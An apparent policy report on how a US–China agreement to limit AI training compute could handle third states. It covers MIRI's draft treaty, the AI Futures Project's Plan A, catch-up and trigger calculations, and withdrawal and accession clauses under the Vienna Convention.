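President Biden extended New START in 2021 without China. On-site inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, which ended its data exchanges, though Russia said it would keep to the limits. He said that before returning, Russia would need to know how the treaty would take the British and French arsenals into account, repeating the claim Semenov had made 51 years earlier.

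In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea. He had also said he wanted to discuss nuclear reductions with both Russia and China, but the Chinese foreign ministry called the idea neither reasonable nor realistic. The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China because its stockpile was large and growing fast.

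The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Trump turned down Putin's offer that day and called for a new and better treaty. Other obstacles besides China's absence were that the treaty allowed no second extension and that neither country had inspected the other's forces for almost six years. But Putin's offer needed only a matching promise from the United States. China's foreign ministry said it regretted the treaty's end but that China would not join disarmament talks at this stage, because its forces were not on the same scale as those of the other two countries. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

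## Proposals for joint control of the chip supply

China and North Korea could build missiles outside the US–Russian treaties because they had their own factories. Hardly any third state could make its own advanced AI chips, because TSMC makes almost all of them. If the United States and China could decide where those chips go, they could also decide how much compute each third state has.

Two detailed proposals start from the idea of joint control of the chip supply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would deny AI chips to any country that refused to join. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, under which the US and Chinese governments would send all chips to inspected data centers and admit other countries later.

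### MIRI's limits applied to third states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop every country from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years if both paused without worldwide enforcement. The catch-up formula gives a similar figure, 22 months, for a state with 4 percent of American compute.

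The draft limits the arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ operations, require permission for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission. Existing models could keep running, but developers could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training. These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 100 times the draft's ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms keep making the same amount of training more effective.

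Members would have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The table assumes the same speed per chip for clusters in countries outside the agreement, and that each cluster works as a single machine.

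| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group allowed without inspection | 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| Yotta's running cluster, India | 8,192 | 21 minutes | 34 hours |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 7 minutes | 12 hours |
| India's public pool | 38,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 253,000 | 40 seconds | 1 hour |

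Each of these clusters could pass the ceiling within two days. A ban on new sales would leave that ability in place for years, so the draft depends on persuading the countries that have these chips to join or stopping them from using the chips.

### What members gain and refusers lose

| | Member | Country that refuses to join |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Sales normally approved; inspectors track every chip | Sales normally refused |
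| Chipmaking machines | Sales only if the United States and China both agree | Sales normally refused |
| Other chips of the 28-nanometer generation or newer | Free trade | Sales only with authorization |
| Renting AI chips in member countries | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed under monitoring, though members could ban it |

The rule on other chips could do the most harm to a country that refuses to join, because it covers the processors in current phones and laptops. Even a government that cared little about frontier AI would have a strong reason to join.

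In a follow-up post, MIRI adds benefits for members and penalties for countries that refuse to join. Members could use the coalition's data centers for socially useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical advice and costs. Countries that refuse could face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials. The draft would also forbid members' citizens from helping with banned research anywhere, since a country outside the agreement might otherwise hire the researchers it lacks. Such a country would not need many researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000, and they cite the head of an Amazon AI lab who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model.

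For India and France, the risks of refusing these terms outweigh the benefits of joining. A member could keep running AI systems but could not train better ones, perhaps for decades. Mistral's latest model probably took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so the company could not lawfully train a successor.

### A council of two

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement by consensus. Either could veto decisions of the technical body that sets the detailed rules. The council could add other powerful states, or invite selected members to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

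A developer in any member country would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before starting a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Mistral would therefore have to open its training code to inspectors from the two countries where its main competitors are based, and either inspector could stop the run.

Scher and colleagues say the council follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, usually including India, and can decide by vote. They argue more convincingly that a small council could act faster. In the 1930s Britain needed separate consent from Germany, the Soviet Union and Poland to change one limit on battleships, and AI advances much faster than shipbuilding. The two founders would also pay the regular budget. None of these arguments would make it easier for an Indian government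 to accept a Chinese veto over Indian AI.

### Force against refusers

The draft's Article XII applies to countries that refuse to join as well as to members that cheat. Members would normally begin with trade and financial restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, and there was credible evidence of a program aimed at superintelligence, any member could sabotage the program, seize its chips or attack its data centers. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians, take no territory and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

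The draft treats any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Members could therefore consider a country that had never accepted those limits a lawful target if it trained an ordinary language model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The UN Charter article that the draft cites allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger justify acting before an attack, but a country that rejected the agreement is unlikely to agree.

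Threats of force are also least credible against some of the most important third states. France, Britain and India have nuclear weapons, and France and Britain can also veto Security Council action. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as examples of how to treat holdouts. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea built its bomb anyway. Cutting off chips should work better than either measure, because almost no country can make its own advanced AI chips, whereas North Korea could make its own plutonium.

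### Plan A's offer to other countries

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario rather than a treaty text, and the AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

The two governments would tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large sites, and could expect to find about 98.5 percent of them. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers that the other side could inspect. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. After that, both countries would raise a shared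 ceiling on AI capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans.

Other countries would join "at some point" as observers with little real voting power. They would follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth AI creates. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, also describes a requirement that developers publish their research findings and better algorithms, which would help these countries.

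This offer is more attractive than MIRI's because members could host and use systems far more capable than today's. It would give Indian leaders the access to computing power they have asked for, but not much say over the rules.

### Whether other countries could do much with AI

Alexander does not think the deal needs these other countries. He calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" because he thinks none of them can do much with AI.

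That fairly describes most single countries in late 2026. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). American companies will run much of the Gulf's compute, and India's best models are about two years behind the frontier.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, puts the combined share of the world's compute held by countries outside the agreement at 12 percent before the deal begins. Alexander counts the 1.5 percent of chips that the parties could not find as one of the main reasons to finish the deal's work within a decade or two. The AI Futures Project estimates that a party would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with those chips. The other countries' share is eight times as large, and they would not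 have to hide it. Under the square-root rule, eight times the chips support research 2.8 times as fast, which would cut ten years to about three and a half.

It is unlikely that all other countries would pool their chips. But the deal in Plan A begins in the late 2020s, when the Abu Dhabi cluster and perhaps the first European gigafactories should be running. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that a government that put everything into a frontier program could plausibly find the energy, staff, money and perhaps even the chips for it. He notes that companies just behind the leaders are struggling, but thinks a government that saw frontier AI as vital to its security would care less about profit.

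Plan A would also make Alexander's premise less true every year. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 10,000-fold by 2040. According to Forethought's summary, the United States then has 35 percent of that compute, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent. A co-author of the plan defends this spread, arguing that more countries with frontier AI would mean less power for any one government or company.

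According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, research at licensed sites would be fully transparent, while an illegal program would be hard to hide. This is a reasonable answer to fears about secret projects, but it does not cover a government that never joins and builds openly, since its work would be legal under its own laws.

### Chips wear out, but algorithms improve

MIRI expects the chips that refusers already have to matter less over time, as they break down and go out of date, but better algorithms work in the other direction. If half of a refuser's chips fail within four years, its computing power falls by about 16 percent a year. Algorithms that reduce the computation needed for training by the same percentage each year would make up for that loss. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed has been falling by two thirds a year. At that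 rate, the surviving half of the chips could train models after four years that would have required about 40 times the original stock at the start.

No refusing country could keep up that pace alone. Most AI researchers and chips are in the United States and China, where the draft would ban such work, and MIRI thinks a country with little compute would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage. But the refusing country would need only one recent year's worth of progress about every six years to make up for its failing chips. A single discovery could supply more than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

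Plan A would give more help to countries that refuse to join, since they could read the published research too. The AI Futures Project expects publication to slow the search for better algorithms, because a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can copy. It also wants regulators to restrict the more dangerous methods. Neither measure would stop a country outside the agreement from using a method once it was public.

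One commenter on the project's announcement went further and suggested that the parties destroy a large part of the world's AI chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter thought it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, a far longer breakout time than an inspected stock of chips could provide. A Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden program would gain more from its chips in a world with few others. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also have to give up some of their most valuable companies.

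### The countries that make the chips

The United States and China do not control the whole chip supply. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coatings for the finest circuits, and chipmakers print those circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Alexander describes the countries outside the United States and China that host such companies as "client states kept on very short leashes".

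Some evidence supports his view. After the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar rules. However, their rules took effect only in July and September 2023, and the purpose was to hold China back. Either proposal would require the same governments to share control of their industries with China. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) reports that existing controls also leak, and concludes that the United States needs its allies' help to tighten them further.

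Taiwan is the hardest case, because China claims the island and joint control would bring Chinese auditors into TSMC's factories. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for chips could get around the problem of Taiwan's legal status, but Taiwanese leaders might still refuse to give Beijing a say over the industry that gives other countries a reason to defend Taiwan.

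A country that refuses the agreement might look for a new supplier. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes a chip industry dividing into American-led and Chinese halves while more regions try to produce chips at home. That division would not help the country if both halves obeyed the agreement. New chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus also depend on ASML's machines, so MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make leading chips if the United States, China and their close allies opposed it. The danger is greater if one of those allies refuses. South Korea, for example, already has advanced factories that could keep running after the agreement began, although they would eventually need foreign parts and service.

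### Data centers within the other side's reach

Plan A would use third countries to deter cheating. In Forethought's account, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other party to keep running. A party that detected a violation could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centers, but it would probably lose its own in return. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

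Mongolia and Canada would then be among the most important countries in the agreement. Their governments could cut off the electricity to most of the two parties' compute, and would have to accept foreign attacks on their territory under the agreement.

The response would have to be very fast. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes a runaway advance in AI about five times faster. An advance that would take a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033, after compute had grown 100-fold, and less than a day in 2040. In terms of the response window, *D* and *R* together would have to fit into two weeks, and later into a few hours.

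A third frontier power would complicate the threat further. If Europe caught up, it would presumably place some data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest, but China and Europe might instead break the deal together.

The parties could not safely ignore other countries' data centers either. Each country in the scenario keeps chips in protected storage with about as much compute as it had before the deal. If the United States and China destroyed all of each other's unprotected chips in 2040 and left other countries alone, those countries would have about 5,000 times as much compute as the two parties combined.

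### Coercion and disputes

Critics of Plan A doubt that either government would give its main rival the power to wreck its economy. Either side could threaten to use that power in a dispute unrelated to AI. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, Chinese leaders might even gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centers. Evidence of a violation would also be less clear than a missile on a radar screen, because experts might disagree about whether a training run was dangerous.

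Forethought worries more that nobody would carry out the threat. For the party that kept the deal, carrying it out would mean losing its own data centers and, later in the scenario, much of the rest of its economy. The violator might already have copied its models to safety. If nobody would carry out the threat, the deal would have encouraged an enormous build-up of compute without a working deterrent.

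The critics' other main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode of the scenario, governments prohibit a training method if most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Governments can already bargain like this without a treaty. If only the United States and China had votes, they could deadlock, and if other countries voted too, one of them might cast the deciding vote. Neither of the two parties would readily accept that, which may be why the plan leaves the observers' rights vague.

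A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought open research and mutual threats would improve on the present situation even without formal procedures. That is a fair defense of a first proposal, but a third state deciding whether to join would want to know how much influence its vote would have.

Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how lenient regulation in a third state, India, could weaken everyone else's rules even after India joined the agreement. The Indian regulator approves a new training method, and the Indian company publishes too little for others to judge it. The American safety agency has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it makes any progress in talks with the Indian regulator, European and American companies have probably copied the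 method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give other founding countries more power. It proposes a joint project in which the United States has the largest role and hosts half the data centers, with the rest in other member countries. Every founding member's leaders can use the kill switches, and each member holds part of the encrypted model weights. A small founder could then stop the project if the larger ones ignored it, which would give it a good reason to join. It could also threaten to stop the project over an unrelated dispute, so the risk of coercion would grow with each additional founder.

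## Clauses that adjust the limits, admit new parties or allow withdrawal

The United States and China probably could not bring every country into an agreement at the start, so they would need rules for what happens when outsiders add chips. The 1930 naval treaty had an escalator clause, which let each party decide alone that an outsider's shipbuilding justified building more ships of its own. An AI agreement could use one or more of five other clauses.

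| Clause | What starts it | Who decides | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare margin | Nothing; it applies from the first day | Both parties, before signing | A third state grows faster than the negotiators expected |
| Limits tied to the largest third state's compute | A higher count of that state's chips | Nobody, once the parties agree how to count | Both parties add chips and become more dangerous to each other |
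| Duty to renegotiate | A third state's compute crosses an agreed level | Both parties together | The talks deadlock |
| Accession with benefits | An offer or an application | The parties and the third state | The third state refuses, or takes the benefits and leaves |
| Withdrawal | A party concludes that its vital interests are in danger | That party alone | The party uses the outsider as an excuse |

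### Spare margin and tied limits

Negotiators could build in a margin by having the two parties pause earlier, or prepare a faster response, than they would need to against each other alone. By the catch-up formula, a state that is 12 months behind reaches the paused frontier in 22 months with 4 percent of the leader's compute, and in 14 months with 16 percent. A nine-month margin would therefore cover two unpredicted doublings of that state's compute, but not a third.

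A margin is most useful to parties that also restrict chip sales, because no margin lasts if the third state's compute keeps doubling every six months. Even if a state with 4 percent had to repeat all the research the leader had ever done, the formula gives only 31 months before it catches up. This is an extreme case, since the state would end up with more compute than the whole United States has now. If the state could buy no new chips, a 24-month lead would hold for about 65 months, longer than the five-year pause in Plan A.

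Alternatively, each party's limit could be a fixed multiple of the largest third state's compute, perhaps ten times. The parties would keep their lead over outsiders without renegotiating. But if the third state's compute doubled every six months, both limits would too. Growth at that rate ends the two-country agreement after 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Tied limits could lead to the same result even if the third state used its chips only to serve customers.

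Limits tied to a third state's compute would also encourage companies to build abroad. If negotiators counted chips by location, an American company could raise the American limit by filling a data center in Abu Dhabi. Counting only the chips under the third state's operating control would close this loophole, but operating control is hard to establish from outside. The parties could cap the yearly increase in their limits so that an outsider's growth did not determine their own, but once the outsider grew faster than the cap, they would be back to a fixed margin.

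### Lowering the limits after a leak

The September 2026 pause proposal would also allow the limits to be lowered. In its main example, a pause permits Model 8, which is 20 percent more powerful than Model 7, while the best open-weight model is as good as Model 5. If someone then leaked a method that made AI development 20 percent more efficient, under the proposal the authority overseeing the pause should strongly consider ordering the destruction of Model 8's weights and making Model 7 the new ceiling. If someone instead released an open-weight model above the ceiling, the authority would reduce the number of chips any one organization may hold.

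The cuts could be large. Suppose a release shortens a party's breakout time from 24 months to 18. With a fixed stock of chips, the party would have to work at three quarters of its former pace to restore the 24 months. Under the square-root rule, that would mean giving up about 44 percent of its chips.

This can work between the parties because the authority can give both of them orders, but it could not give orders to a third state. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the main rules on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. Article 35 requires that consent to be in writing (FCDO 1980, the British government's edition of the text).

 

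Cuts by the parties could help an outsider. If the parties destroyed their newest models and fell back three months, a state with 4 percent of the leader's compute would draw level in about 17 months instead of 22. If they gave up 44 percent of their chips, a state with 9 percent of the leader's compute would then have 16 percent. The parties would have fewer chips to respond with if the state kept advancing after it drew level, although drawing level with a lower frontier is not dangerous in itself.

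The proposal can slow an outsider only by reducing what that outsider gets from the parties. Destroying Model 8 would stop developers in a third state from training on the model's answers, and the parties could cut chip sales at the same time. The proposal also includes the option of attacking the data centers of especially harmful actors but does not specify when. After a release by a third state, the parties would have to choose between restoring the balance with each other and keeping their lead over that state.

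### Finke's test case

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, asked in July 2026 how an agreement to limit AI should end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have capped the computing power used to train a model, and that some countries outside the agreement have a much smaller but real ability to build frontier AI. In this scenario, no member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

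He surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None lists conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave.

Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit. He cares most about whether a condition tracks the real risk, then about how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties used it successfully. A fixed end date is easy to verify but tracks the risk poorly. Progress in safety research tracks it well, but nobody has agreed on how much progress would be enough. A right to leave after "extraordinary events" preserves governments' freedom, but it tracks the risk poorly and is hard to verify.

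He therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organization to work out the conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Any member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

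Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because of third states, and would leave it out if none of them had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He considers a country that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build the data center. The members would need to be free to act in time to stay ahead. Using Epoch AI's data from April 2026, he puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months and the fastest completed frontier data center at about four months. He chooses four months' notice to cover the faster case.

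Four months' notice for withdrawal is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years.

The notice period may still be too long for the test case. If the members took a month to notice the construction, a site built in four months would open a month before they were free to respond. If the site took 12 months to build, they would be free to respond seven months before it opened. Finke notes that monitoring chips could give earlier warning, and that faster construction would make his figure out of date. But a shorter notice period would give each party less warning that the other is about to restart.

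### A trigger for renegotiation

Finke's build times can also help set the level of third-state compute at which the parties must renegotiate. The calculation below, which is this report's own and not Finke's or Gan's, estimates how much compute a third state can have before it would catch up faster than the parties could respond. It uses the build times to work out how long the parties would take to respond, rather than how long the third state would take to build a data center.

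Let *r* be the third state's compute as a share of the leader's, so that its research capacity *k* is √*r*. With capacity doubling every year, the catch-up formula is

√*r* (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 1 − 2^(−*L*/12).

For a lag *L* of 12 months, the right-hand side is one half. Solving for *r* gives

***r* = [0.5/(2^(*T*/12) − 1)]².**

Suppose the parties need one month to detect the growth, four months of notice and 12 months to build new data centers. Then *T* is 17 months, and

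*r* = (0.5/1.670)² ≈ 0.09.

The parties would have to act when the third state reached about **9 percent** of the leader's compute. If they could build in four months, *T* would be nine months, and

*r* = (0.5/0.682)² ≈ 0.54,

or about **54 percent**. The table adds a state that starts from an open-weight model seven months behind the frontier, and one that can buy no more chips.

| Parties' response time | 12-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag, no new chips |
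|---|---|---|---|
| 17 months (12-month build) | 9% | 4% | 26% |
| 9 months (4-month build) | 54% | 24% | 93% |
| 5 months (idle chips, no build) | 223% | 99% | 300% |

Nine percent of the current American total is about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The finished one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi would stay below that level but would exceed the 4 percent trigger if the Emirati government took control of all its chips.

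A trigger of 9 percent comes too late for a state that grows into it, because the state has already been catching up. A state that begins the pause with 4 percent reaches 9 percent after seven months. By then it needs fewer than 15 more months to catch up, but the parties need 17 to respond. They would have to act when it reached about 7 percent, or about 5 percent if it had begun with 1 percent. A trigger based on the estimated time left would avoid this error, but the parties would have to agree on the state's lag as well as its chips.

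The trigger percentage must also be measured against the leader's compute on the day of the pause. If the leader's chips quadrupled in a year and the trigger stayed at 9 percent of its current compute, a third state could have 36 percent of the leader's compute at the pause before talks began. A state 12 months behind with that much compute would catch up in about 10.5 months.

One month is a reasonable detection time for construction that satellites can see, but not for hidden work. In Gan's main example, the lowest level of inspection that deters cheating would take an average of 31 months to discover a secret program. If detecting a third state's growth took six months, as it might with dispersed or underground sites, the 9 percent trigger would fall to about 4 percent.

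Keeping enough idle chips installed and powered would change the result most, because the parties would then need only the month of detection and four months of notice. A third state 12 months behind would need more than twice the leader's compute to catch up first, so the agreement would not need a trigger below parity. Data centers still allowed to serve customers would have much the same effect, because their operators could quickly switch them to training.

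However, idle chips would shorten each party's own breakout time. The parties could reduce this danger by storing the chips at sites with inspectors from both countries, who would see at once if someone started using them.

Once a third state crossed the trigger, the parties would still have to agree on a response. The obvious one is to raise both limits. Another is for both countries to commit to the same verified safety research, which in Gan's model makes cooperation more valuable to each and lets the agreement last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Gan also suggests response deadlines that get shorter as catch-up times shrink, or an earlier scheduled restart.

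The treaty would need to specify what happens if the talks fail. If the limits lapsed automatically, a party that wanted to race could end them by refusing every offer. If they stayed in force, the party more exposed to the outsider would probably withdraw. A short automatic increase in the limits, followed by another round of talks, might give both parties less reason to refuse offers or withdraw.

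### Leaving because circumstances have changed

If the agreement had no withdrawal clause, a party that wanted to leave would have to show, under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implied it. It would then have to give 12 months' notice.

Article 62 offers another ground for withdrawal, a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks a likely case would be a third state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

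The rise of a third state could well meet the last two conditions. A party that promised to stop because it led the world might fairly argue that its lead was an essential basis of the promise. But it would struggle to show that nobody had foreseen the change. The UAE, India and the EU have announced their plans, and a treaty with a trigger for third-state compute would prove that the negotiators had expected it to grow.

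Hungary made a similar argument and lost. In 1977 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube, and in May 1992 it ended the treaty with six days' notice, citing political change, the project's falling profitability, and new environmental knowledge and law. In *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that the environmental developments were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty contained articles designed to accommodate such change. It added that courts should accept changed circumstances as a ground for leaving a treaty only in exceptional cases.

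A government could argue that its own case is different because it had foreseen a third state's growth but not its speed. The judgment does not rule this out, since it concerned a dam, which is very different from a race for military power. But under Article 45 the government could lose the right to make this argument if it had watched the third state grow and kept treating the agreement as valid. It also could not rely on a change caused by its own breach, such as supplying the third state with prohibited chips. Article 65 normally requires at least three months' notice, and an objection from the other party would lead to a formal dispute.

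The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has not ratified it. This probably makes little legal difference, because the court treats Article 62 as largely customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. No court could force either party to keep its data centers idle, so the law would mainly affect whether other governments accepted the exit as legitimate. Finke notes that many states still do not recognize North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

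An explicit withdrawal clause is therefore safer than Article 62 if it ties withdrawal to evidence. The parties could require a withdrawing government to name the third state and publish its estimate of that state's compute. This would make a pretext easier to recognize, though a determined government could still leave.

### Terms for new parties

The accession clause is the only one of the five that can put a third state's chips under limits. In return for joining, the parties could offer that state chips, access to models, technical help or a vote, as the nuclear suppliers offered India reactors and fuel in 2008. As with India, the parties would concede least by making an offer early, so they would do best to negotiate well before the third state reached the trigger.

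One risk is that a country joins, receives a million chips as a benefit and withdraws four months later. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving a treaty does not undo rights that a state acquired while the treaty was in force, so the country could probably keep chips it had bought. The parties could instead lease the chips or keep operating control of the data centers. India would probably object to both, because it hopes to escape dependence on foreign suppliers.

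Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state agreed to it because of a threat of force that violates the UN Charter. MIRI's draft allows attacks on the data centers of countries that refuse to join, so a country that joined under that threat might later argue that its accession was never valid. Article 52 does not mention trade, so a threat to withhold chips would not raise the same problem.

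Each new party would also make the limits harder to change. The United States and China could amend a two-party treaty whenever they agreed. Once others joined, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would give every party the right to take part in negotiating an amendment, and the amendment would not bind a party that rejected it. If India joined and later rejected a lower chip limit, it could remain under the old limit while the founders moved to the new one. The founders could avoid this by writing a different amendment rule into the original treaty, such as a vote that binds every party, but a country with no vote would have little reason to accept that rule.

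### A wider agreement from the start

The parties could avoid many of these problems by negotiating with more countries from the beginning. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks. According to allAfrica (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to apply the rules. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework as "globally inclusive".

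None of the listed elements would cap chips or training runs. The framework could still support a US–China limit by giving inspectors common tests and getting third states used to outside evaluation. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that summit participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Access to shared pools would be a good benefit to offer countries that join, because no single government would control how the pools operate. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested a harsher incentive, making market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call.

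One argument for wider talks is fairness. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley told the summit that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. Countries may also be more willing to obey an agreement they helped to write, and India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how long resentment of other countries' rules can last.

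But negotiations among many countries are slow. The UN held its first government-level dialogue on AI governance only in July 2026, and GDN Online reported that it was not intended to produce a treaty. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. The Vienna Convention took more than ten years to get the 35 ratifications it needed to take effect, though governments had less reason to hurry over treaty law than they would over dangerous AI.

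Delay would increase the risk. If the world's compute keeps doubling every seven months, it would grow about 11-fold during two extra years of bargaining, and better models would leave less time between the permitted level and a dangerous one. Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. He meant this as a warning, but it is also a good reason for those two countries to begin without waiting for everyone else.

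Finke assumes that the members would be China and the 32 NATO countries, which would be a compromise. This group would include France, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and with them Mistral and ASML, but it would leave out India, the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and so most of the factories that make advanced chips and their memory. A smaller group chosen for its chips and chip factories would cover more of the risk with fewer governments. The United States and China could also sign first but consult India and the Gulf states while drafting the accession terms, which would delay the limits less than giving every country a veto.
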